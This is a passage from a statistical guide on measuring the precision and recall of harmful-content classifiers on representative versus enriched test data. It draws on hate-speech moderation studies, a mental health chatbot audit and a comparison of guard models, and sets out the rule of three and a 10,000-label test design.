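A builder can separate the effect of prevalence from other differences between the two tests by restating the precision of both at the same prevalence. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) defines a calibrated precision for this purpose, which scales the number of false positives to match a chosen prevalence. Any remaining difference comes from the posts, the labels or chance.

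Calibrated precision can't replace sampling weights, because it assumes that the harmless posts in the test are typical. The classifier wrongly flags 41% of harmless posts in the equal sample, but only 0.9% in the corpus. The true precision is 14%, while the unweighted sample gives 30%, and restating the sample's precision at a prevalence of 0.2% would give 0.5%.

### Current language models on representative data

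The follow-up to HateDay, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested GPT-5.1 on 30,000 random tweets per language. The model received a definition of hate speech and answered yes or no. Much like the older classifiers, it reached high recall only with very low precision. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the prompt may have caused part of the problem. It listed "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group" as a sign of hate speech, while the annotators followed Twitter's policy, which covers direct attacks and incitement.

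The older classifiers were still useful for ranking. Their best average precision was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on the language or country, but about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers conclude that these models are good enough to prioritize posts for moderators, but not to remove posts automatically.

Results are better for some other harms. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing a language model's labels and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The model had flagged all six and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, a precision of 55%. With so few cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%. Such risk is also unusually common on a mental health app. At the 0.05% rate of suicidal messages that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT,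 the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

Testing on enriched data can lead to choosing the wrong model. *Baszta* discusses Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety model that flags a wide range of content. It scores well on Polish test sets in which at least 44% of the items are harmful. In an earlier test on real user traffic, however, its precision was 11.4%, compared with 77.7% for Bielik Guard, a more selective Polish model. Qwen3Guard covers categories that the Polish labels leave out, so some of its apparent false alarms may be correct under its own rules.

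Two hypothetical classifiers show how the order can reverse. The broad one has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts, while the selective one has a recall of 70% and wrongly flags 0.5% of them.

| Share of harmful posts in the test | F1, broad classifier | F1, selective classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The order doesn't always change. In the Nigerian tests, Tonneau and colleagues found that the models' ranking stayed broadly stable across the three sets.

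### The rule of three

The 3/*n* rule used in earlier sections gives a 95% upper limit on the share of positive posts when a random sample of *n* posts contains none. If the true share is *p*, the chance of finding no positives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so if the true share were higher than 3/*n*, a sample would contain no positives less than 5% of the time.

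In the Ash audit, clinicians found a risk in six of 600 conversations, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. Because only 1% of the conversations involved a risk, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash missed half of them.

To bring the limit down to 0.05%, the builder needs 3/0.0005, or 6,000 random labels, with no positives among them. If some positives turn up, the limit needs more labels:

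| Positives found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Labels needed for a 0.05% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 12,600 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 15,500 |

Planning for exactly 6,000 labels is optimistic, because a sample of that size has a 45% chance of containing at least one positive even if the true rate is only 0.01%. In the invented corpus, about 0.06% of unflagged posts are harmful, so labeling 6,000 of them would find about four harmful ones. No number of labels could justify a 0.05% limit there, because the true rate is above it.

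The right limit on missed harm depends on how rare the harm is. For threatening hate, which makes up 0.017% of posts, a limit of 0.05% would allow more missed threats than there are threats in total. If a classifier has found threats amounting to 0.017% of the corpus, a recall of at least 90% means that missed threats are at most 0.0019% of posts. Showing this takes about 160,000 labelled posts with no threats among them. Human labels would cost about $80,000 at 51 cents each. A language model might label the posts for $4,000 if it saved as much as Pinterest's did, but the limit would then cover only threats that the model can recognise.

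### A test with 10,000 labels

A good test combines a random slice with an enriched set. In the invented corpus, the builder could divide 10,000 labels like this:

| Part of the test | Labels | Positives expected | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slice of the whole corpus | 6,000 | 12 | Finding misses anywhere in the ranking |
| Top 0.1% | 1,500 | 750 | Precision |
| Next 0.9% | 1,500 | 150 | Precision |
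| Next 9% | 1,000 | 5 | Misses just below the cut-off |

The builder should choose the classifier's cut-off before looking at these labels. The training data should exclude near-duplicates of the test posts and, where possible, other posts by the same authors. As before, annotators label all four parts in the same mixed batches, and each post's weight is based on its total chance of selection.

By itself, the slice might show that the classifier caught 8 of 12 positives, which is consistent with recall between 35% and 90%. The weighted combination narrows the recall estimate to about 70%, plus or minus 16 points, and gives a precision of 14%, plus or minus 1.4 points. Adaptive methods can do better on some tasks. The method in *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) chooses test items in batches, based on the labels collected so far, and can estimate a whole precision-recall curve.

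The results belong in three separate places in the write-up:

- **Random slice:** the raw counts of flagged and unflagged posts, harmful and harmless, with no weighting. Anyone can check these, and they don't depend on the scoring model.
- **Weighted estimates:** precision and recall for the corpus, with intervals and the number of missed positives behind the recall figure.
- **Enriched set without weights:** recall for each kind of harm and each language, for comparing versions of the classifier. These figures need a label stating that they don't describe ordinary traffic.

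If the builder wants to claim that the classifier reduces how much harmful content people see, recall should count views instead of posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used a random sample of tweets to estimate the share of hateful tweets that moderators would reach, and a separate sample drawn in proportion to early likes, replies and shares to estimate how much engagement with hate the moderators would prevent.
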